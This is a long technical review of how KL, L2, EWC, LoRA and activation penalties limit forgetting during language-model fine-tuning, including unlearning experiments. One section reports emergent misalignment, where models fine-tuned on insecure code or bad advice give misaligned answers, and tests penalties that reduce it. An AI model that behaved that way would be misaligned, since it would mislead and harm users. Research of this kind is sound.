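Biderman and colleagues compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, for programming and mathematics. They measured forgetting on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 per cent of programming problems, and the model with a rank-256 adapter solved 22.4 per cent. On the forgetting benchmarks, the model with the adapter averaged 61.7 per cent and the fully fine-tuned model 54.5 per cent.

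Adapters forget less partly because they learn less. But when the training data was programming questions with answers, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on new problems (49.8 against 49.7 per cent) and still forgot less. Lower ranks learned less and forgot less, so rank works as a rough control, though it sets no bound.

The advantage did not extend to mathematics. After training on mathematical web pages, the rank-256 adapter scored 61.6 per cent on the old benchmarks and full fine-tuning scored 61.3. On school mathematics problems, full fine-tuning scored 29.3 per cent and the adapter 20.3. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

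In the same work, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The weight decay pulled weights towards zero, not towards the reference model, so this comparison did not test L2-to-initialisation. The rank limit does exclude updates that full fine-tuning would make. In continued training on code, capturing 90 per cent of the variance in the updates from full fine-tuning required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter.

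In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally accurate. LoRA still forgot less, so weaker learning cannot fully explain the difference.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that the two methods change the weights differently. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to each matrix's existing singular vectors, the directions along which it stretches its inputs, while LoRA added new ones with large singular values. They call a singular vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. A vector can meet this condition even though the original vectors span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original singular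 vectors has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

Intruder dimensions appeared in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97 in one set of RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, and 0.59 for the Llama models.

To test for causation, the researchers shrank the largest intruder in each matrix after training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 0.3 of their size reduced forgetting by 33.3 per cent and accuracy on the new task by 0.1 per cent. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the size of the new directions matters, because the intervention changed their size but not their number.

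Training settings can reverse LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, RoBERTa models trained with LoRA forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. Setting α to 8 at every rank, instead of to twice the rank, gave the same accuracy on the new task but much more forgetting. A small α therefore did not keep these models close to their starting point.

LoRA also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with adapters of every rank than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest with the lowest ranks. Merging loosens the rank limit, since six merged adapters of rank 8 can change a matrix in up to 48 directions. The researchers suggest keeping separate adapters for separate tasks.

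They also propose counting intruder dimensions as a check that needs no data. Of two models that do equally well on the new task, the one with fewer intruders has probably forgotten less. But rescaling individual neurons changes a matrix's singular vectors, so the count can change even when the base and fine-tuned models still compute the same outputs. A developer can also measure the update's norm and the KL on prompts from outside the new task, neither of which can be determined from the rank.

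## Internal representations: what each constraint leaves free to change

KL, L2-to-initialisation, EWC and a rank limit all restrict a model's activations only indirectly. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations) or a steering direction found in the reference model can therefore fail on the fine-tuned model, even when the two models' outputs look the same.

### When two models give identical outputs

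The last step in a language model turns a vector of activations into a probability for every token. Let h(x) be the last-layer vector for a text x, and let v(y) be the output vector the model stores for token y. Then

π(y | x) = exp( h(x) · v(y) ) / sum over all tokens y′ of exp( h(x) · v(y′) ).

The number h(x) · v(y) is the token's logit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models of this form, which include GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. It starts from an earlier theorem about two such models whose last-layer vectors have the same dimension. If the models give the same probabilities on every input, and a condition called diversity holds, then an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's.

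The proof is short. Pick any token y0 for comparison. The sum in the denominator cancels when we subtract log-probabilities:

ln π(y | x) − ln π(y0 | x) = h(x) · ( v(y) − v(y0) ).

If a second model, with vectors h′ and v′, gives the same probabilities, then

h(x) · ( v(y) − v(y0) ) = h′(x) · ( v′(y) − v′(y0) ).

For last-layer vectors of length d, take d tokens and stack the differences v(y) − v(y0) as the rows of a matrix V, and likewise V′ for the second model. Then V · h(x) = V′ · h′(x), and if V is invertible,

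h(x) = M · h′(x), with M = V⁻¹V′.

The matrix M is the same for every text. Diversity means that the differences between output vectors span the whole space, so an invertible V exists. This requires more tokens than dimensions, a requirement GPT-2 easily meets with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions. Diversity also means that the last-layer vectors span the space, which makes M invertible. If some direction had no effect on any token's probability, the diversity condition would fail and the model could store anything along that direction.

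The theorem guarantees that if a linear probe can read a concept in one model, some linear probe can read it in the other, though it may need to be a different one. A probe that computes w · h in the first model has to become (Mᵀw) · h′ in the second. A steering vector s, which a developer adds to the activations, has to become M⁻¹s. For example, if M swaps two coordinates, an unchanged probe for the first feature reads the second one instead.

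### When the outputs are only nearly identical

Fine-tuned models never match their reference exactly, and a small KL does not guarantee a nearly linear relationship between the two models' last-layer vectors. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of models whose KL is arbitrarily close to zero but whose last-layer vectors are far from linearly related.

An example with four tokens and two dimensions shows how this works. The output vectors all have length ρ:

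| Token | Output vector, first model | Output vector, second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (ρ, 0) | (ρ, 0) |
| dog | (0, ρ) | (−ρ, 0) |
| car | (−ρ, 0) | (0, ρ) |
| plane | (0, −ρ) | (0, −ρ) |

The second model has the same four vectors, with those for "dog" and "car" swapped. In both models, a prompt's last-layer vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the right answer's vector. A prompt whose right answer is "dog" therefore has the vector (0, 1) in the first model and (−1, 0) in the second.

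Both models give the right answer the same probability on every prompt. They differ only in how they rank the wrong answers. When the answer is "cat", the first model gives "dog" a logit of 0 and "car" a logit of −ρ, and the second model does the reverse. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident, and the KL between them shrinks:

| Length ρ | Probability of the right answer | KL | Squared distance between logits |
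|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.13 | 18 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.015 | 72 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00007 | 288 |

KL shrinks because it multiplies each log-ratio by the token's probability. At ρ = 12, the first model gives "dog" a probability of about six in a million on a "cat" prompt, and the second gives it about 160,000 times less. The log-ratio is 12, but multiplied by that probability it adds only 0.00007 nats to the KL.

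The last-layer vectors don't depend on ρ, so their mismatch remains. In the first model, the two coordinates sum to 1 for both animals and −1 for both vehicles, so a linear probe can tell animals from vehicles perfectly. In the second model, the animals are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the vehicles are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, so no linear probe can separate them perfectly, even though the KL between the two models' outputs is only 0.00007 nats.

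Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this kind. As they raised the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

The construction relies on a near-certain answer to every prompt. In real text, "cat" and "dog" are both plausible after some prompts, and a swap would produce a substantial KL there. Measuring KL on varied prompts therefore constrains the last layer more than the example suggests, though Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

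Similar permutations also appeared in ordinary training. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers, trained from different random seeds, arranged their classes differently. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance does not imply equal representations. The KL between the two classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so the result does not show how much representations can differ when KL is small. In a separate synthetic task, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

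### A distance that does limit the last layer

The last column of the table suggests a better measure than KL. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the same lead authors and others study the squared distance between the two models' logits:

D² = average over prompts of ||z(x) − z0(x)||²,

where z(x) lists the logits for all tokens, shifted so that their mean is zero. A developer can compute it by taking the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary and subtracting their average. D² counts a change in a log-probability equally whether the token is likely or not.

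The 2026 paper proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (d · μ),

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits, and so measures how much the logits vary in their least variable direction. If D² is a tenth of d · μ, the correlation is at least 0.9. In the four-token example, D² and d · μ both equal 2ρ², so the guaranteed minimum is zero at every length. The actual correlation is 0.5, because one direction still matches perfectly and the other doesn't match at all.

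KL and the logit distance are related by two inequalities. The first, D² ≥ 2 · KL, always holds, so a small logit distance guarantees a small KL. The other direction requires every token to have a probability of at least τ under both models, with τ below 1/3. Then

D² ≤ ( 4 · (ln τ)² / τ ) · KL.

For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the factor is at least about 23 million, because τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, a value it reaches only if all tokens are equally likely. Guaranteeing a D² of at most 1 would therefore require a KL below 0.00000005 nats. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the bound would allow a typical logit to change by about 2.2, which multiplies a token's odds by nine.

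Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities. With τ at one in ten billion, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³, and at a KL of 0.01 the bound allows a typical logit to change by about 2,000. The bound adds nothing here, because its own assumption already limits the change in any log-probability to 23. A better proof could not tighten the bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that its dependence on τ is close to the best possible. For example, if a token's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the only other token takes up the difference, the KL is 0.006 nats but the first token's log-probability has changed by 6.9.

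The paper tests the consequences in distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. One teacher learned to recognise 33 species in artificial bird images. It also learned 33 attributes, such as crest colour, that a linear probe could read from its last layer. The students trained only on its species outputs, some by minimising KL and others by minimising the absolute or squared differences between logits.

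| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student, KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL student was the best of the four at naming species, but a probe could read almost nothing about the attributes from its last layer (guessing would give 3 per cent). This is probably because the attributes showed up mainly in the small probabilities the teacher gave to the wrong species. In a further test, KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions in the last layer, while the logit students needed at least six.

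The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of KL, because in this experiment and a synthetic one, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL from the teacher than the students trained on KL. They had copied the teacher better by both measures, which could explain part of the gap. The gap was smaller on photographs of 100 kinds of object, where the correlation was 0.52 for the KL student and about 0.77 for the logit students.

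Matching logits also has a drawback. A language model's logits for absurd continuations may be mostly noise, but D² gives them the same weight as the logits for sensible ones. Nielsen and colleagues mention this trade-off and leave language models to future work.

Both papers cover only the last layer. Two models with identical outputs on every input can still have earlier layers that aren't linearly related, because one model could store a quantity a as a³ and take the cube root in the next layer. The constructions show only that a mismatch is possible. They don't start from shared weights, whereas a fine-tuned model begins with exactly the reference model's activations, and fine-tuning usually doesn't reward rearranging them.

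### Equal outputs from different starting points

The starting weights can matter even when the final outputs are nearly the same. Lee, Foote and colleagues studied this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) while trying to remove abilities from language models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English text alone. The second model served as an "oracle" that showed how a model should behave if it has never learned Korean.

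They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, with KL as the loss. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. KL approached zero for both students.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the student that had started from random weights, which learned it at about the same rate as the oracle. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where the bilingual model's counterpart could do all four operations and the oracle could do only addition and subtraction.

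The most natural explanation is that the first student still had much of the machinery for Korean and had only stopped using it. This is compatible with the theorem about identical outputs because the machinery could be in earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover, or in the small differences in output that remained.

However, learning speed is an indirect measure of what a network contains. In the two-weight model, one setting learned fifty times faster than an equivalent one, although neither had any hidden ability. Differences in weight scale could likewise have made the first student faster at learning anything. Training all three models on a language none of them had seen would help separate the two explanations. The consistency across learning rates and two quite different abilities makes a hidden ability more likely.

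The experiment shows that developers who want to remove an ability from a model cannot rely on its outputs matching those of a model without the ability, even when KL is nearly zero. Starting from the reference model's weights helps preserve its internal structure, because training tends to leave in place whatever the new objective doesn't force it to change. For the same reason, an ability that seems forgotten after fine-tuning may be easy to restore.

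Lee and colleagues went on to damage the starting weights deliberately. They first trained a model to suppress the unwanted ability, then replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, and trained the damaged copy to match the outputs of the undamaged one. With higher α, the ability came back more slowly, but repairing the model took more computation. For Korean, the gain in resistance was roughly proportional to the extra computation. For multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

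This is the reverse of an L2-to-initialisation penalty. With α at 0.6 and no noise, the weights move by 60 per cent of their length before the repair begins, whereas the Qwen2.5 base and instruction-tuned models were only about 2.4 per cent apart. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, Lee and colleagues used an α of 0.25 and no noise to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Relearning slowed, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88 per cent. They suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

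### How limits on weights carry over to activations

An L2 penalty limits how far a single layer's activations can move, and it also discourages rearrangements. Swapping the roles of "dog" and "car" in the four-token example requires large weight changes, so a strong L2 penalty would prevent it, but a KL penalty would hardly discourage it once the model is confident.

EWC protects internal activations less, because a weight that changes them without affecting the outputs gets a low coefficient. The coefficients are also low when the model is nearly certain of its answers, so the ranking of the wrong answers can change with little penalty.

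For a layer input x, a LoRA adapter adds a vector BAx to the layer's output, and this vector is always a combination of the r columns of B. A probe direction w that is perpendicular to all those columns gives the same reading as before, because w · (BAx) = 0. With a rank of 16 and a width of 4,096, the layer's output for a given x cannot change along any direction in a 4,080-dimensional space.

This guarantee does not extend through the network, because adapters in earlier layers change x itself and the non-linear steps that follow can spread a change into other directions. Training also fits the columns of B to the task, so they are not random. If the task involves the concept that a probe is meant to detect, they may well point along the probe's direction.

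### Penalising changes in activations directly

A developer can also add a penalty on the activations themselves:

average over prompts of ||a(x) − a0(x)||²,

where a(x) and a0(x) are the activations of the new model and the reference at some chosen layer. RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tested, has a term of this kind. On text about the unwanted subject, it pushes the activations towards a random direction, and on other text it keeps them close to the original ones. LDIFS, the activation penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested, is another example.

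Like an L2 penalty on weights, a penalty on activations can change when the network is rescaled in a way that leaves its function the same. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger but doesn't change the network's output. If fine-tuning changes the activation by 0.1 in the original network, the squared penalty is 0.01. In the rescaled network, the same fine-tuned function changes the activation by 1, so the penalty is 1.

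The penalty also doesn't depend on how later layers use an activation. If the next layer multiplies the first activation by 10 and the second by 0.1, changing either by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, but the first change moves the next layer's result by 1 and the second by 0.01.

The choice of layer affects how serious this is. In many transformers, the main vector that runs from layer to layer passes through RMSNorm before each use. RMSNorm divides the vector by its size, so stretching one coordinate would alter all the others. Once RMSNorm's gains have been moved into the matrices that follow, the only linear changes to this vector that can leave the model's outputs unchanged for every input are rotations, reflections and a common change of scale. Rotations and reflections don't affect the squared distance, and a common change of scale multiplies it by the same factor everywhere, so a penalty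 on this vector is less arbitrary than one on the neurons inside a layer.

Another remedy is to measure each change relative to how much the reference activations normally vary:

average over prompts of ΔaᵀΣ⁻¹Δa,

where Δa = a(x) − a0(x) and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. If we rewrite both models with an invertible matrix G, so that a becomes Ga, then Σ becomes GΣGᵀ and the factors cancel, as they do for the full Fisher matrix. In the ReLU example with an original variance of 1, the penalty is 0.01 in both versions. The drawback is that directions in which the activations barely vary receive the most weight, and some of that variation may be noise. If only the fine-tuned model is rewritten, the value still changes.

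If the output vectors v(y) stay frozen, a small activation distance at the last layer also guarantees a small KL. Each logit changes by Δh · v(y), so D² is at most s² times the average of ||Δh||², where s is the largest singular value of the matrix of output vectors, and KL is at most half of D². A small KL does not guarantee a small activation distance, as the four-token example shows. As with KL, the guarantee applies only to the prompts in the average.

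### Checking the representations after training

Canonical correlation compares two models' activations on the same text. It finds one direction in each model's activations so that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Applying an invertible linear map to either model's activations doesn't change the mean of these correlations, so the mean can be used to test for the linear relationship in the theorem. It can also be computed at other layers.

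The calculation needs many more tokens than the layer has dimensions. With 4,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it would give a perfect correlation even for unrelated activations. Finding the directions on one set of texts and measuring the correlations on another avoids this error. Losing a single concept can also leave the mean almost unchanged. If one of the 4,096 directions loses its counterpart entirely, the mean falls by only about 0.0002.

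A high canonical correlation doesn't show that a probe trained on the original model still works on the fine-tuned one, because the correlation doesn't change when the representations undergo an invertible linear map. CKA, another common measure, stays the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but a rotation alone can make a probe fail.

To check directly whether a direction still carries a concept after fine-tuning, a developer can train a probe on the reference model's activations and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. If its accuracy holds up, the direction still carries the concept. If its accuracy falls, the developer can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model. If the new probe works, the concept is still linearly readable but has moved, so any steering direction for it needs recomputing too. If the new probe also fails, the model has lost the concept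 or stores it in a non-linear form, as the second model in the four-token example does with animals and vehicles. Steering needs a separate test, since a model may contain a readable feature that has little influence on its answers.

Relearning speed can reveal abilities that neither the outputs nor a probe shows. The developer trains a copy of the model on the ability and records how quickly it improves. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, because a single badly chosen rate can make a model look more resistant to relearning than it is. The developer also needs a baseline for that speed, ideally from a model that never had the ability. Few developers can afford to train one, but they can instead measure how quickly the model learns a new skill of similar difficulty.

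## Comparing the constraints on the same tasks, and choosing one

It would be easy to choose a constraint if someone had trained the same model on the same task with KL, L2-to-initialisation, EWC and LoRA in turn and compared what each run preserved. The main published comparisons each cover only part of this. Some test which quantity best predicts forgetting across many runs, most of them without a penalty. Others measure the effect of training with a penalty. These two kinds of evidence should be considered separately, because a quantity can predict forgetting well in ordinary runs and still be a poor thing to penalise.

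### What predicts forgetting in a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the most predictors, using a three-layer network small enough to train thousands of times. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. When shown a digit, the network had to name any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for an even number. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

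Several answers are correct for each digit, so two networks can be equally accurate but have very different output distributions. One version of supervised fine-tuning labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. Each method produced about 500 networks, using 15 learning rates, two schedules and checkpoints saved during training.

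For each candidate measure, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variance that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of weight change | 0.58 |
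| L1 weight change | 0.34 |
| L2 activation change | 0.55 |
| L1 activation change | 0.52 |

Both directions of KL were far better predictors than any measure of weights or activations, although the researchers computed KL only on digits, the new task. The Fisher-weighted distance used clothing images, which should have helped it, but many runs probably moved too far for its quadratic approximation to KL to be accurate. The table has no row for plain L2 distance, the quantity an L2-to-initialisation penalty uses. Rank could not predict anything because every method made full-rank changes to the weight matrices.

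These figures are correlations and don't test the effect of penalties. No run had an L2, EWC or activation penalty, and the only penalised version was reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.1. A higher learning rate probably increases both KL and forgetting, so the two could rise together even if reducing KL another way did little to reduce forgetting.

One experiment comes closer to testing causation. The researchers built "oracle" labels that are always correct and stay as close as possible to the original network's answers. They took the original probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest. Suppose the original network is shown an even number and gives a probability of 0.2 to "0", 0.3 to "4" and 0.5 to the odd digits combined. The oracle label is then "0" 40 per cent of the time and "4" 60 per cent. A network that learns these labels has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.5)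 ≈ 0.69 nats from the original. A network that always answers "0" is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 nats.

Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as that network on both tasks. In this small network, the target distribution mattered more than the training algorithm. This is good evidence for choosing targets close to the starting model, though training on distant targets with a penalty may not have the same effect.

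For the language models, the corresponding R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score that equals 1 when two models have the same texts as close neighbours. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 against the original and the supervised model scored 0.56. Activations and outputs therefore changed together in the language models, although activation distance had been a weak predictor in the small network.

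### Replications with language models

Two later studies checked the link between KL and forgetting, and both found it less regular. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested each model on the other tasks. For two small models, they estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across both models, three training methods and three tasks.

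The pooled correlation of 0.52 probably understates the link between KL and forgetting. KL reached 1,255 nats on the arithmetic puzzle but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks, while the amount of forgetting was often similar. Pooling the tasks therefore hides much of the pattern within each. When the correlation is calculated for each task from the published values, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two, with six values per task.

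Most of that correlation comes from the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning, which had low KL and little forgetting every time. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of supervised data, one from the initial model and one from a larger model. In four of the six comparisons between them, the run with the higher KL showed less forgetting. Forward KL therefore distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised training well, but did not reliably rank the supervised runs by how much they forgot.

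Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal obtained weaker results when they taught models new facts from documents (*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, 2026). They correlated the average KL per token on the training data with the loss of skill in following instructions and in mathematics. The documents came from KUP, a collection of 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what the models know, and BioASQ, a collection of 3,226 biomedical documents.

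| Model | Documents | Correlation, instructions | Correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations on the biomedical documents are negative, meaning that runs with a higher KL tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be larger than about 0.81 in size to differ from zero at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of these is. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less for KL to predict. The study gives good reason to doubt that a correlation as high as the one in the digit network holds everywhere, but it is too small to show that the relationship reverses.

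KL on the new task is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace measuring the abilities a developer wants to keep, particularly when choosing between two runs that both have high KL.

### Where the training answers come from

Besides adding a KL penalty, one can keep KL low by training on the current model's own answers, known as on-policy data, as reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on chemistry questions with four training objectives. Two used on-policy answers and two used fixed answers, and in each pair only one also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the fixed-answer methods with lower KL and less forgetting, so learning from wrong answers did not explain the difference.

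Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Supervised training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised Llama 3.1 8B's general knowledge score by 11.1 points but cut its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points and left its average on the other tasks unchanged. Removing the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.05, had little effect on either result except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

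Training on answers generated by the initial model still caused a great deal of forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from that model before training and kept the correct ones. One might have expected very little forgetting, because keeping only correct answers is the same operation as the oracle's rescaling. A likely reason for the difference is that five answers cannot represent a distribution over whole texts as well as a few hundred labels can represent a choice among ten digits. Training for two epochs on the same few answers then pulls the model towards those exact texts.

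Runs that generated new answers with the current model at the start of each epoch matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with mild forgetting or none. This takes less computation than generating answers at every step, but it requires some way to check which answers are correct. In a simulation with overlapping bell curves, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the target was far enough from anything the initial model produced.

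### KL and LoRA with the same documents

Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained with constraints, in a rare side-by-side comparison of plain fine-tuning, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, and a rank-16 adapter. For each model, all three methods used the same learning rate. The table shows the results for the news passages, in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on questions about the passages, and "loss" is the average decline in following instructions, mathematics and programming.

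| Model | Gain, plain | Gain, KL | Gain, LoRA | Loss, plain | Loss, KL | Loss, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.4 | 24.6 | 20.1 | 16.5 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.2 | 10.9 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 9.2 | 7.1 | −2.0 |

LoRA caused much less forgetting than plain fine-tuning in every row, but also less learning in three of the four. The KL penalty made a large difference only for the smallest model. The pattern was less clear on the biomedical documents. For Qwen2.5 7B, the KL penalty beat LoRA on the new questions and all three old skills. With LoRA, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse on biomedical questions than before training. The biomedical test has only 209 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

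These comparisons do not settle which constraint is better, because the runs learned different amounts. In a separate sweep, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained without a constraint at ten learning rates and chose the run that learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on each of the three skills. For Llama, that run scored 33.9 per cent on the news questions and 82.0 on following instructions, while the run with the KL penalty scored 33.7 and 64.9. Using a lower learning rate without a constraint therefore preserved about 17 points more on following instructions, with almost the same amount of new learning.

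The comparison is somewhat unfair to KL, because its coefficient and learning rate had no such sweep. Still, it suggests that a constraint in studies of this kind may look effective only because it slowed the model's learning, which a lower learning rate also does without any added constraint.

Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method puts KL in the main objective. A frozen copy of the original model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training sees only that sentence and learns to match the copy's predictions:

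loss = KL( π0(next sentence | beginning) || π(next sentence) ).

The training target is what the original model would write if it had the new facts, so it stays close to the original's way of writing. Qwen2.5 7B trained this way scored 44.2 per cent on the news passages, against 40.9 for plain fine-tuning. Its instruction-following score fell by 3.0 points, against 14.9 for plain fine-tuning. For teaching facts, improving the target worked better than adding a penalty while training on a poor target.

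### Penalties tested against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested penalties on a different kind of damage, misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 bad examples from one of four fields, then asked it eight general questions, each in three formats. A language model judged whether the answers were misaligned. Every run, including those described here as having no penalty, used a rank-32 adapter.

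The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions. LDIFS is the penalty on changes in activations. For the last column, the developers added 5 per cent harmless examples to the training data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals.

| Training data | No penalty | KL | LDIFS | Chosen safe data |
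|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.3 |

KL removed about nine-tenths of the misalignment on all four datasets. Each score comes from one run, and two entries for KL on legal data with the same coefficient differ, at 2.21 and 2.96. Variation of that size doesn't affect the main result, but it makes the ranking of KL against the chosen safe data uncertain. With a 32-billion-parameter model, KL again cut misalignment, from 40.8 to 5.8 per cent on legal data and from 35.4 to 2.5 per cent on medical data.

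LDIFS had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence against penalising activations. Kaczér and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1, and none changed the model's answers much, either on general questions or in the training field. The penalty was probably too weak at all of these values to influence training. A fair test would raise the coefficient at least until the model began to learn less.

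The sweep of the KL coefficient shows how much the penalty also reduced the behaviour in the training data. "General" is the rate of misaligned answers to general questions, and "field" is the rate of harmful answers to questions in the training data's field.

| KL coefficient | Legal, general | Legal, field | Medical, general | Medical, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
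| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Most of the change happens between coefficients of 0.03 and 0.3, so a developer who tried only 0.01 and 1 could easily miss it. On medical data, a coefficient of 0.03 halved the general misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour. No coefficient removed nearly all the general misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour intact. The narrow behaviour here is giving bad medical advice, but it stands in for whatever a customer is legitimately trying to teach. The chosen safe data left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged.

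### When KL blocks the new task

To test how the penalties affect harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic tasks in which the operators change meaning. In one, plus and times are swapped, so 4 + 2 is 8. On three such tasks, plain fine-tuning scored 30 to 38 per cent, while the model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1 scored 0 to 1 per cent, the same as before training. On arithmetic with the usual operators, the KL model scored 48.2 per cent, compared with 37.0 for plain fine-tuning.

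A simplified calculation suggests that the formula alone doesn't explain so complete a failure. Suppose one token decides the answer, and the reference model gives the new answer a probability p. Training minimises −ln q + λ · KL, where q is the new model's probability for that answer. With reverse KL, setting the slope to zero gives

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) + 1 / (λq).

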